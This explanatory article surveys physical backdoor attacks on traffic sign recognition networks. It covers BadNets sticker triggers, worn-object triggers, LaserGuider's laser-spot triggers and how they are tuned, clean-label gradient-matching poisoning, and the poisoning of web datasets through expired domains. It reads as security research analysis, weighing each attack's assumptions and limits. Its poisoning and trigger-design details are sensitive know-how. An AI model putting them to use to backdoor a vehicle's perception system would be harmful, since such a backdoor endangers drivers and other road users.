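# Physical backdoor attacks on traffic sign recognition with laser spots and other projected triggers

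## Traffic sign recognition, backdoors and physical triggers

A physical backdoor attack on traffic sign recognition makes a vehicle's software misread a road sign when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears on it. The attacker first adds altered images to the training data, so that the trained network contains a backdoor, a hidden link between the trigger and an output the attacker chose. Later, the attacker puts the trigger on a real sign, and the network misidentifies the sign. When the trigger is absent, the network reads signs about as well as one without a backdoor. The first triggers were stickers and other solid objects. More recent ones use light, such as a laser spot, which an attacker can project from a distance and switch off.

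### From camera frame to sign label

Traffic sign recognition software finds and identifies road signs in camera images, and it is now common in cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least thirteen offer windshield cameras for this purpose. Some systems only inform the driver, while more automated ones try to act on the signs.

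The camera captures the whole street, so a sign takes up only a small part of each frame. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company Qualcomm that has to handle signs of 10 by 10 pixels, the size a sign can appear at 200 metres. A detector first searches the frame, here with help from a distance sensor, and draws a box around each sign. A tracker then links the boxes from one frame to the next as the sign gets larger. Another network estimates whether each sign is readable, partly hidden, or relevant to the road the car is on. The planner, the software that decides how the car moves, can then ignore signs that do not apply to the car.

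A detector is a network that locates signs in a whole street scene and labels them. A classifier has the easier task of assigning one label to a cropped image that already contains one sign. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a classifier in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*. They crop each sign out of its scene, resize the crop to 224 by 224 pixels, and have the network pick one of 454 categories. A detector can overlook a sign or report one on a blank wall, which a classifier cannot do because its input is already cropped to a sign. An attack's high score against a classifier therefore does not show whether a detector would have located the marked sign. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used cropped signs in *LaserGuider*, the central study of laser triggers.

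### How a few false labels plant a backdoor

Developers train a traffic sign recognition network on images labeled with the correct sign class, instead of writing rules for what each sign looks like. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every sign class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. A loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the sum of these losses over all the images in many small steps.

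The procedure takes the labels on trust, and data poisoning exploits this. Imagine a training set of 1,000 sign images. An attacker picks 50 of them, showing all sorts of signs, adds the same yellow square to a copy of each, labels all 50 copies "speed limit", and puts them in with the rest. Training now lowers a sum with two parts:

total loss = (loss on the 1,000 clean images with their true labels) + (loss on the 50 altered images with the label "speed limit")

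At first the second part of the loss is large, because the network gives a marked stop sign almost no chance of being a speed-limit sign. Each altered image may add forty times as much loss as a clean one that the network already gets right. The network can't reduce this loss by using the sign's shape, because the training set also contains the same stop sign without the square and with its true label. The 50 altered images all have the yellow square, and the other 1,000 don't. A large network could in principle memorise the altered images one by one, but learning to respond to the square lowers the loss on all of them at once, and only that response carries over to new photographs.

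The poisoning rate is the share of training images chosen for alteration, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), defines it this way. Some papers instead divide by the size of the enlarged set (50 in 1,050, or 4.8%), a difference that is trivial at low rates but considerable at high ones. The survey also covers subtler attacks, in which the altered images keep plausible labels and the manipulation works on the network's internal representations. Attacks that use false labels are older and easier to understand.

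### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, which is the sign class the attacker wants it to report. This rate excludes images that truly belong to the target class.

Suppose the target label is "speed limit". A tester shows the model 1,000 ordinary photographs and it classifies 960 correctly, so clean accuracy is 96%. The tester then shows it 100 photographs with the trigger, but excludes 20 from the count because they show real speed-limit signs, for which "speed limit" is the right answer. If the model labels 72 of the remaining 80 as "speed limit", the attack success rate is 90%. If the tester had kept the other 20, a model with no backdoor would have scored 20% just by classifying them correctly,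 which is why Xu and colleagues remove real target signs.

An attacker needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy, and either is easy to get alone. A network that labels every image "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy is so low that any developer would reject it after the first test. A normally trained network has excellent clean accuracy but no backdoor. The combination makes the attack hard to notice because developers usually check a model on images they have held back from training. If none of those images contains the trigger, the check measures only clean accuracy.

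Papers define attack success differently, so their success rates are not always comparable. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on a defence, includes an attack that aims only to make the model misclassify traffic signs, whatever the wrong label. It defines success as one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. Its 99.2% success rate therefore means that accuracy fell from 85% on clean signs to below 1% on triggered ones. It does not show which wrong signs the model reported.

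### Backdoors and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered at the time of use to fool a model whose training nobody tampered with, whereas a backdoor attack begins with tampering during training. The two attacks can look alike from the roadside, since in both a sign carries an odd mark and the software misreads it.

An attacker who makes an adversarial example does not need to alter the training data, but has to find a pattern that happens to fool the trained model. This requires access to the model or a stand-in. Wang and colleagues, who tested adversarial stickers on commercial cars, computed the patterns on public models because manufacturers keep their own closed. Success then depended on whether a pattern also fooled the cars' models. The search also largely determines what the pattern looks like, and the attacker has to reproduce that pattern on the sign well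 enough for a camera to pick it up.

Most of the difficulty in a backdoor attack is in the preparation, when the attacker must get altered images into a training set or control the training itself, possibly long before any car is on the road. The attacker can choose almost any trigger, including an inconspicuous one, and on the day of the attack only has to show it, without further computation. Light can serve as a backdoor trigger or create an adversarial example, and researchers used laser beams to make adversarial examples before anyone used laser spots as backdoor triggers on signs.

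Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone found a way to prevent adversarial examples. They regard an adversarial example as a bug in a benign model, whereas a backdoor uses a network's intended ability to respond to particular properties of its input. This seems right, because making a network ignore small disturbances would not obviously erase a response it had learned from labelled data. Other methods might still detect backdoors, however.

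### BadNets and the sticker on the stop sign

*BadNets*, from New York University, was one of the two papers of 2017 and 2018 that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, and work on traffic signs usually starts from it. The paper considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The company is the attacker and controls the whole training process, which gives it much more power than an attacker who only contributes images.

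The attack targeted Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image that might hold a sign and then classifies each region. The dataset contained 8,612 images of American roads, with the signs sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. They were digital imitations that software added to the training images. The software scaled each one to the size of the sign but could not tilt it to match the sign's angle. Altered stop signs were labeled "speed limit".

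| Trigger in training | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks would pass a validation test because their average accuracy stays close to the honest network's. However, the last column shows that the bomb trigger reduced accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, the class used for the false labels, by twelve points. A customer who checked accuracy class by class might have questioned the result.

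A network with a sign backdoor had three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer (the last layer that scans the image for local patterns) that became active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor also survived partial retraining. After the final layers of a backdoored network trained on American signs were retrained on clean Swedish ones, it read 74.9% of untriggered Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. For a network that never had the backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger was present.

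All these rates come from images with triggers drawn onto them. *BadNets* tests a physical trigger, a real object recorded by a camera, in only one photograph. The photograph shows a stop sign near the authors' office with a yellow Post-it note on it, which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This result shows that a real object can work in place of a drawn trigger, but not how often it does.

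### Worn objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested that step properly in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, using faces instead of signs. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. This gave 3,205 images, 535 of them clean. Their attacker can add mislabelled photographs to the training data but does not control training, which is closer to the position of someone who poisons a public dataset.

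In the main experiment, a quarter of the training images contained a trigger. On VGG16, one of three network designs tested, six of the seven trigger objects reached attack success rates of 98 to 100%, with equally high clean accuracy. Results on the other two designs were slightly more mixed. On DenseNet, white tape had an attack success rate of only 81%, and clean accuracy fell to between 90 and 94% for most triggers. Networks without a backdoor had an attack success rate of about 10%, which would be expected with ten people to choose from if the count included the target person's own photographs.

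Earrings failed as a trigger on VGG16, with an attack success rate of 69%, and they lowered clean accuracy to 92%. Wenger and colleagues traced the failure to position. A map of the image regions that drive the network's decision showed that they are concentrated in the middle of the face, away from the earrings. When they edited the earrings onto the face, success rose to 99%, and when they moved sunglasses off the face, success dropped from 99% to 81%. If the same holds for traffic signs, a trigger should work better on the face of the sign than on the pole or the background, though an experiment on human faces cannot establish that.

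The team also trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana drawn in by software, then tested them on people wearing the real things. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the drawn ones. An attacker could therefore poison the training set without photographing real triggers, as LaserGuider later did with drawn laser spots.

The main weakness of the study's attack is that it needs a lot of poisoned data. Wenger and colleagues put the requirement at 15 to 25% of the training data, which is plausible for a set of a few hundred faces but hard to imagine for Zhao and colleagues' collection of more than one million training images. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) needed much less in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. With a pair of traffic cones as the trigger and less than 3% of the data poisoned, they misled lane-detection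 software about 96% of the time.

### The limits of attached triggers

Gu and colleagues made sure that no cars were near while their Post-it note was up, and took it down as soon as they had the picture. The precaution illustrates a problem with attached triggers, which work on every passing vehicle with the backdoored network for as long as they stay in place. *FIGhost* (2025), a paper on fluorescent-ink triggers, lists this lack of control among the drawbacks of earlier physical triggers, along with the need to remove them by hand.

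Xu and colleagues make the most complete case against attaching triggers to objects. An attacker has to reach the object, and many road signs are too high for that. The trigger has to be in place before the vehicle's camera arrives, which gives others time to notice and remove it. It also stays on one sign, so attacking several signs requires placing a trigger on each in advance.

How much it matters that a trigger is visible and must be attached depends on the target. A person who wants to pass as someone else at a face recognition gate can wear the sunglasses, and Xu and colleagues concede that attachment is no obstacle there. Other researchers have chosen visible objects that nobody would find unusual. Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Dangerous Cloak*, hid people from detectors with a shop-bought T-shirt, and *DETOUR* (2026) describes a detector backdoor that responds to a mug. Traffic cones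 are similarly ordinary on a road, but any such object would look out of place on the face of a stop sign.

Some problems with physical triggers are unrelated to how they are attached. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested fixed-pattern triggers with a moving camera, at distances of 1 to 5 metres and over a wide range of angles, and the success rate fell markedly as distance and angle changed. A projected spot is also a fixed pattern, so there is no obvious reason it would avoid this problem. Projection does avoid touching the sign and leaving evidence on it, which were the reasons Xu and colleagues gave for turning to lasers. Unlike a sticker, however, it requires someone to be present with a clear view of the sign when the vehicle passes.

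## What the attacker must control, and how realistic that is

A threat model lists what an attacker can do, what they know, and what they cannot do or access. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker with fairly modest powers during model training and at the roadside, but a real attacker would still have to obtain each of them.

### The LaserGuider threat model

At the training stage, the attacker can only alter a dataset and publish it online, where a developer downloads it and trains a network on it. The attacker cannot change the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) or the training algorithm. The attacker in *BadNets* has much more control, because it is the company that trains the network.

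The attacker may, however, know the details of the victim's network. Xu and colleagues consider this reasonable because developers often use well-known architectures and standard training algorithms. The attacker uses this knowledge to tune the drawn spot, training a network with each setting of size, position, transparency and brightness and keeping what works best. To test how much this knowledge matters, the team tuned the spots on ResNet-34 and used the same settings against three other architectures. The blue spot's attack success rate was 95.3% on ResNet-34 and between 89.8% and 99.5% on the others. The red spot's rate fell from 90.5% on ResNet-34 to 85.3% on GoogLeNet, 83.2% on YOLOv8 and 70.7% on ViT. The attack can therefore work without knowledge of the model, though less reliably for some spots.

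Before tuning, the attacker must also collect photographs of real signs with real laser spots, because the procedure scores each trial network on them. The threat model does not list this requirement.

At the roadside, the attacker can influence the network only by shining light on the sign, and cannot touch the sign or alter the digital image that the camera passes to the network. The attacker must be close enough to recognise the sign and reach it with an ordinary laser. *FIGhost*, in arguing for its own ink-based method, points out that people can see the laser while it is on and may trace it to its source.

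Xu and colleagues concede that attackers may have no direct financial motive to target self-driving cars. The researchers use sign recognition as a test case for a method they expect to work on other tasks too.

### Why the attack needs both halves

A network that Xu and colleagues trained on clean data labelled none of their laser-lit signs "stop and yield", the target label. Its attack success rate was 0%, against more than 90% for the backdoored networks. The light alone did not produce the error the attacker wanted, although the clean network may have misread lit signs in other ways, which this rate does not count. Poisoning alone also achieves little, because the backdoored networks still read more than 95% of ordinary signs correctly.

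The light on the road also has to match the training images. A network trained with drawn red spots gave the target label to only 5% of signs lit with a green laser, and one trained with green spots gave it to 2% of signs lit with a red laser. The attacker must therefore choose the light before publishing the dataset, then use the same kind on the road after a developer has trained a network and put it into cars.

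An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset may not know which cars to target, because publishing it does not reveal who trains on it and a car with the backdoor looks like any other. The threat model does not address this problem. An attacker who trains a network for a known customer would not have it.

Two related attacks, *FIGhost* and *FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), use fluorescent ink that shows up under ultraviolet light, but they make different assumptions.

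| Attack | Power over training | Knowledge of the victim's network | Contact with the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaserGuider | Publishes an altered dataset | May know the architecture and training algorithm | None |
| FIGhost | Controls all of training and publishes the finished model | Complete | Puts ink on it beforehand |
| FRBAT | Alters the training data only | None | Puts ink on it beforehand |

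*FIGhost* assumes the most. Its attacker uploads a finished network to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face and needs a developer to adopt it, but can check beforehand that the backdoor works. The attacker in *FRBAT* knows nothing about the network or how the developer prepares the images. Both attackers have to reach the sign in advance, which Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid. *LaserGuider* comes closest to requiring neither contact nor inside knowledge when the attacker tunes the spot on a different architecture from the victim's.

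### False labels that a person could find

All three attacks rely on false labels, which are the easiest part of an attack to discover. Xu and colleagues started with 16,130 cropped sign images from TT100K, a public collection of Chinese street scenes. They copied a random 806 of them (5%), drew a laser spot on each copy and labelled the copies "stop and yield". Anyone looking at a copy would see a coloured spot on the sign and, in nearly every case, the wrong label.

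The 16,130 images fall into 66 classes, an average of about 244 per class. In a target class of that size, the 806 added copies would outnumber the genuine images by more than three to one. A developer who scrolled through that class would probably notice that most of its signs were wrong.

It is less certain that anyone would look, since one reason to download a labelled dataset is to avoid labelling it. A human check would be valuable because the two automated filters that Xu and colleagues tried on the training data missed most of the altered images.

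The attack could also fail without anyone noticing it if the developer mixes the downloaded images with many others. In a collection of a million images, the same 806 would make up less than 0.1%. The lowest poisoning rate that Xu and colleagues report is 2.5% for each of two spot colours, which gave attack success rates of 80 to 89%. Their experiments do not show whether the backdoor would work at a rate thirty times lower.

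### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker can avoid the false labels with a clean-label attack, in which every altered image keeps its correct label. Abbasi and colleagues contrast this with attacks that use false labels, known as "dirty-label" attacks. In a clean-label attack on signs, every altered image labeled "stop and yield" would show a "stop and yield" sign, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

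Correct labels make the backdoor harder to plant. A false label pushes the network to rely on the spot, but when a real "stop and yield" sign has the same spot, the network can get the label right from the sign itself. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes this as the trigger competing with the ordinary features of the target class. Many clean-label attacks therefore use a stand-in network to compute a strong enough trigger. *Checkerboard* instead uses a fixed pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks with similarly small changes to the image. Such a pattern is easy to add to an image file, but it is hard to see how anyone could project it onto a sign and have a camera record it accurately.

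Physical triggers have received less attention. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) studied them in face recognition and animal classification. Suppose an employee wants a face recognition system to identify him as the company's chief executive whenever he wears a certain pair of sunglasses. The attacker needs photographs of the employee in the sunglasses, but leaves them out of the training data. The training data instead includes correctly labelled photographs of the chief executive, without sunglasses, whose pixels the attacker has slightly changed.

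The most successful way of computing these changes was gradient matching. A gradient describes how a network's weights should change to reduce its loss on some set of images. The attacker first works out g_goal, the gradient that would teach the network to label the employee in sunglasses as the chief executive. The next step is to adjust the pixels of the chief executive's photographs until their own gradient, g_poison, points in nearly the same direction, by making this quantity as small as possible:

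mismatch = 1 − (g_poison · g_goal) / (‖g_poison‖ × ‖g_goal‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When they point the same way, the fraction equals 1 and the mismatch is zero. Training on the correctly labelled photographs then moves the weights in the same direction as training on falsely labelled photographs of the employee in sunglasses would.

Dao and colleagues tested the method on 21,238 images of ten volunteers, using five randomly chosen pairs of people. They altered 5 or 10% of the target person's images, which is a much smaller share of the whole set. When they let each pixel value change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255, the attack succeeded 85 to 100% of the time. With a limit of 8 steps, which makes the changes harder to see, the success rate was 51% or less for four of the five pairs. Simply adding photographs of the target person in sunglasses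 failed completely for those four pairs, as expected if the network could already recognise the face.

In the fifth pair, unusually, the network mistook the source person in sunglasses for the target 26% of the time before the attacker had added any images with the trigger. Dao and colleagues suspect that the target's eyeglasses caused this, because removing training images with strong trigger features sharply reduced the success rate. An attacker could look for such coincidences in a dataset and choose the trigger accordingly.

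The same method worked much less well on animals. With a tennis ball as the trigger and cats as the source class, it reached only 5 to 36%, even at the limit of 16 steps. Dao and colleagues think this is because sunglasses cover features that matter for recognising a face, whereas a tennis ball leaves the cat in plain view. A clean-label laser attack may also work poorly, because a laser spot leaves most of the sign visible. However, the study tested neither signs nor light, so the comparison is only suggestive.

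The attack has other limits. The attacker knew the victim's architecture in the main experiments, and each set of altered images worked for only one source class, whereas a LaserGuider backdoor makes the model classify any sign with the right spot as the target class. Unintended objects or people could also activate the backdoor, which might lead someone to report the fault. The published version of the work, *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* by Dao, Doan and Wong, still describes existing physical backdoor attacks as dependent on changed labels.

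*Narcissus* (2023) made an earlier claim to the contrary. Its clean-label attack needed to alter less than 0.05% of the training set, and the paper reports that the trigger also worked in the physical world. Dao and colleagues object that the paper gives too little detail about its physical experiments to support firm conclusions. They also note that the trigger is a conspicuous pattern, unlike the everyday objects they used.

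Han and colleagues found a different way to get altered images past annotators, though they demonstrated it on lane images, not signs. Software normally shrinks a camera image before passing it to a network, and an attacker can alter the image so that its content changes when it shrinks. The annotator checks the full-size image, where the lane markings match the annotations, but the network trains on the changed version. Han and colleagues argue that annotation companies are more likely to inspect the original images than the intermediate results of training. A developer could detect the change by checking the images after resizing.

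### Getting altered images into a public dataset

After making the images, the attacker still needs a developer to train on them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can modify a training set and study the consequences. They found two ways an outsider could actually modify one.

The first exploits datasets that are lists of web links, each with a label or caption. A developer who downloads the data gets whatever the links lead to at that time, which may differ from what the maintainers saw when they compiled the list. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying for them, and the next buyer controls every image hosted there. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets in 2022 and estimated that $1,000 would buy control of 0.02 to 0.79% of the images in each. For LAION-400M,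 which has about 400 million captioned images, $60 would have bought 0.01%, or roughly 40,000 images.

The second way exploits datasets built from periodic copies of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who can predict when a page will be copied makes a malicious edit just beforehand. The edit remains in the copy even if moderators undo it on the site within minutes.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the images but not their labels. False-label attacks such as LaserGuider may still be possible, because the attacker can choose links that already have the desired label and replace the images behind them. If a link captioned "stop sign" now leads to a picture of a speed-limit sign, the caption is false although nobody has edited it. Any check the maintainers made when they compiled the list would have covered only the original picture.

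These results date from 2023 and are limited evidence about traffic signs, because the ten datasets contained faces or general web images with captions, not road signs. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. After they warned the maintainers, the maintainers of six datasets added integrity checks by publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, which lets developers tell if it has changed. These checks also reject images that someone has harmlessly resized or cropped.

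The expired-domain attack does not work on a dataset that its maintainers distribute as a fixed set of files. The attacker would have to persuade developers to download an altered copy, or get images into the original before its release. LaserGuider assumes that developers will download the altered copy. For ethical reasons, Xu and colleagues never put their poisoned data online, so they tested what happens after a developer trains on the images but not whether any developer would. More recent work does not test this either. *FRBAT* starts with an attacker who already has access to the training data, and *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) studies the effect of altered images when human annotators assign the labels, so the attacker cannot use false ones.

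### Where makers of sign recognition get their data

How much of this applies to cars on the road depends on where manufacturers and their suppliers get their training data. The papers on laser and ink triggers do not examine this. Xu and colleagues mention a growing reliance on third-party datasets, platforms and pretrained networks, but for neural networks in general. Wu and colleagues assume developers who get their data from third parties. *FIGhost* names Tesla, Nissan and Honda as companies that use sign recognition and warns about models from public websites, but does not show that any of the three uses such models.

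A company that trains on a downloaded set of labelled signs would match LaserGuider's assumptions most closely. It would still have to choose the altered version, miss the false labels, and add so few other images that the poisoning rate stays high. This seems more likely for a research group or a small developer than for a large manufacturer, but these papers don't contain enough evidence to be sure.

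If a company collects images with its own vehicles and has people label them, an outsider cannot supply false labels. The attacker would need help from inside the company or its annotation contractor, or a clean-label method that works for light on signs, which Dao and colleagues do not provide. If a carmaker buys the recognition system from a supplier, the same questions apply to the supplier, whose data the carmaker may be unable to inspect.

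A company might also start from a pretrained network and continue training it on its own signs. That would expose the company to an attack like *FIGhost*, in which the backdoor is already in the model, so checking the company's own images would not reveal it. The partial retraining on Swedish signs in *BadNets* suggests that further training might weaken the backdoor without removing it.

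## How the poisoned training images are made

Xu and colleagues made their poisoned training set by drawing laser spots on images with ordinary image editing. Deciding what the spots should look like was harder, because a network trained on drawn spots must later respond to real laser light. Their first guess gave an attack success rate below 40%. After they searched through different positions, sizes and brightness levels, the rate rose above 90% for all three laser colours.

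### The clean photographs

The photographs come from TT100K (Tsinghua-Tencent 100K), a public dataset that Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2016) presented in *Traffic-Sign Detection and Classification in the Wild*. They started with 100,000 panoramas from Tencent's street-view service, covering ten regions in five Chinese cities. Cameras mounted on vehicles or carried on the shoulder had recorded a view about every 10 metres. Zhu and colleagues cut off the top and bottom quarters of each panorama, where signs are unlikely, and sliced the rest into four square images. People then marked every sign by hand with a box, an outline and a class label. Only about 10,000 of the 100,000 final images contain signs, with roughly 30,000 signs in total.

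Xu and colleagues used the boxes to crop the signs and dropped every category with fewer than 16 training images. This left 16,130 training crops and 7,969 test crops across 66 categories. The cut-off is fairly low, since Zhu and colleagues had trained their network on only the 45 categories with at least 100 examples. Ultralytics' *TT100K Dataset*, a software company's guide to its version of the data, lists 221 categories, so the cut-off still excludes many kinds of sign.

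Most of the signs in TT100K belong to a few common categories, so an attacker who picks images at random will draw most of the spots on signs in those categories. If the attacker picks 5% of the images, a category with 16 images will have less than one altered copy on average, and a 44% chance of having none. The network may therefore have to apply a response it learned from common signs to rare ones.

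TT100K is an unlikely source of training data for a production car, because Zhu and colleagues release it under a non-commercial licence and ask commercial users to contact them. It is a sensible choice for an experiment because other researchers can download the same images.

### Copying, drawing and relabelling

Xu and colleagues define the poisoned training set as follows:

P_train = T_train ∪ {(x^δ, y^t) : x ∈ T_select}

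T_train is the clean training set, and T_select is the set of images randomly selected from it. For each image x in T_select, the attacker makes a copy x^δ with the spot δ drawn on it and gives the copy the target label y^t, here "stop and yield". The symbol ∪ means the attacker adds these copies to the clean set. With 806 images selected, the poisoned training set has 16,130 + 806 = 16,936 images.

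Because the originals stay in, every altered copy has a twin that is identical except for the spot and, in nearly every case, the label. (The exceptions are copies of genuine "stop and yield" signs, whose label was already right.)

A network that ignored the spot would have to give both pictures the same probabilities. Its lowest possible combined cross-entropy loss on the pair would be about 1.4, reached by giving each of the two labels a probability of 0.5. A network that responds to the spot can give each picture's label a probability of 0.99, for a combined loss of about 0.02. Training therefore favours responding to the spot, as it did with the yellow square in the earlier example.

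An attacker could instead replace the selected originals with the altered copies. The network could still learn the difference between marked and unmarked no-parking signs, but the unmarked ones would also differ in angle, lighting and background. Replacement would also remove 806 correctly labelled examples, which might lower clean accuracy a little. But keeping the originals makes the attack easier to find, because a developer could pick out most of the altered copies by searching the dataset for near-identical pictures with different labels.

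The same procedure can plant two triggers at once. Xu and colleagues divided the 806 selected images into two nearly equal groups and drew red spots on one and green spots on the other. In one version, they labelled both groups "stop and yield". In another, they gave the green group a speed-limit label, so the colour of the light determined which wrong sign the network predicted.

Training then proceeds as usual. In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, for 200 passes through the poisoned set. They measured the network at five points between the 100th and 200th passes and averaged the results.

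### Four settings for a drawn spot

Xu and colleagues drew the laser spots on the training images, which is less laborious than taking hundreds of photographs of real signs under a real laser. They matched the colour and outline of the light from three laser pointers. The red and green spots are circles, and the blue one is a rectangle. Four settings control the rest of the spot's appearance.

**Scale (K)** sets the size of the spot relative to the sign:

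K = longer side of the crop / radius of the spot

For the blue rectangle, half the longer side replaces the radius. K runs from 2 to 14 in whole numbers, and a larger K means a smaller spot. A circular spot covers π/K² of a square crop, from 79% at K = 2 to 1.6% at K = 14. In a crop 120 pixels square, K = 6 gives a radius of 20 pixels, and the spot covers roughly 9% of the crop. Many of the drawn spots must be tiny, because small signs are the most common in TT100K. In a crop 30 pixels wide, a spot with K = 6 is 10 pixels across.

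**Opacity (W)** runs from 15 to 255 in steps of 15. The software multiplies each pixel of the drawn spot by W/255, so W = 90 leaves 35% of the full value. Xu and colleagues do not explain how the software then combines the dimmed spot with the sign underneath, although this affects what the network learns. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, give the usual formula for mixing a trigger into an image:

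altered pixel = (1 − α) × original pixel + α × trigger pixel

If a pure red spot is blended into a white sign with α at 90/255, it becomes pale pink and any lettering under it remains visible. If the dimmed spot replaced the sign's pixels instead, it would be a dark red disc that hid whatever was underneath. Xu and colleagues describe spots with a low W as more transparent, so they probably blended the spot with the sign.

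**Location (L)** has two values. The software puts the spot either at the centre of the sign or at a random point on it.

**Highlight (H)** is on or off. When it is on, the software brightens the middle of the spot.

These settings represent conditions that vary with real light. Focusing a laser pointer changes the size of its spot and the brightness of the spot's center, strong daylight makes the spot look fainter, and the spot can fall on any part of a sign.

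### The search for good settings

The four settings allow 2 × 13 × 17 × 2 = 884 combinations for each colour. Testing a combination means training a network and scoring it on LaserMark, Xu and colleagues' own collection of photographs of laser-lit signs. Training 884 networks per colour would take a great deal of compute, so they adjusted the settings one at a time.

To estimate which settings mattered most, the researchers first ranked them by how far changing each one moved the attack success rate, up or down. They trained one network with the spot at the centre, K = 6, W = 90 and no highlight, then four more with a single setting changed in each: K to 8, W to 120, the location to random, or the highlight to on.

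Next, they tuned the settings one at a time, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. For each setting, they tried every value while holding the other three fixed, then kept the value with the highest success rate. This takes up to 2 + 13 + 17 + 2 = 34 runs. The total is at most 39 runs per colour, about 4% of the number needed for a full search. An attacker who reused the results of repeated combinations would need slightly fewer.

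For all three colours the order was location, scale, opacity, highlight. This ranking depends on how much each setting was changed in the trial, which limits what the agreement shows. Switching from the centre to a random position covers the full range of the location setting, whereas raising the scale setting from K = 6 to K = 8 covers only a small part of its range of 2 to 14. Raising K from 6 to 14 might well have put scale first.

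Xu and colleagues repeated the search with scale before location to test whether the order mattered. The table compares the settings and success rates from the two searches.

| Spot | Search order | Location | Scale K | Opacity W | Highlight | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Location first | Random | 6 | 90 (35%) | On | 90.5% |
| Red | Scale first | Random | 5 | 90 (35%) | Off | 87.1% |
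| Green | Location first | Random | 6 | 60 (24%) | On | 93.2% |
| Green | Scale first | Random | 7 | 75 (29%) | Off | 90.1% |
| Blue | Either | Random | 4 | 150 (59%) | Off | 95.3% |

The red spot ended with its original size and opacity, so all of its improvement, from below 40% to 90.5%, came from placing the spot at random and brightening its middle. The green spot also kept its original size. The search changed both size and opacity only for the blue spot.

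Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by no more than 0.4 percentage points during the search, so the attacker could choose settings based only on attack success.

### How much each setting contributed

The team also applied the settings from each stage of the ResNet-34 search to two other networks, GoogLeNet and ViT. The results show how much each stage added to the attack success rate.

| Network and spot | Starting values | After location | After scale | After opacity | After highlight |
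| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet, red | 40.7% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 85.3% |
| GoogLeNet, green | 48.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 88.8% |
| GoogLeNet, blue | 57.2% | 70.9% | 76.4% | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| ViT, red | 31.3% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 70.7% |
| ViT, green | 52.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| ViT, blue | 58.1% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

A repeated figure means the search left that setting unchanged. For the red and green circles, random placement accounts for most of the gain on both networks. For the blue rectangle, random placement added only 5 points on ViT, while enlarging the spot added 35. On GoogLeNet, the changes in placement and opacity each added between 13 and 14 points. An attacker who ranked the settings on ViT might have found a different order for blue.

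### Why random placement works better than the centre

According to Xu and colleagues, a network trained on images with every drawn spot at the centre may learn to respond only to a red spot there. Placing the spots at random means that position no longer helps to predict the label, so the network learns to respond to a red spot wherever it is. This is more useful to the attacker because real spots do not all fall in the same place.

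Li and colleagues showed that a backdoor can depend strongly on the trigger's position. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures of animals and vehicles, using a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attack succeeded every time when the square was in its original position, but the success rate fell below 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels.

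To remedy this, they randomly flipped each poisoned picture during training, shrank it by up to four pixels and padded it back to size, so that the square appeared in varying positions. They then tested both versions of the attack on pictures shrunk by four pixels and padded. On a VGG-19 network, the original attack succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the one with varied training pictures succeeded 100% of the time. In a small physical test, they printed some of the triggered pictures and photographed them from near and far. The varied version fooled the network on all the photographs they show, and the original version failed.

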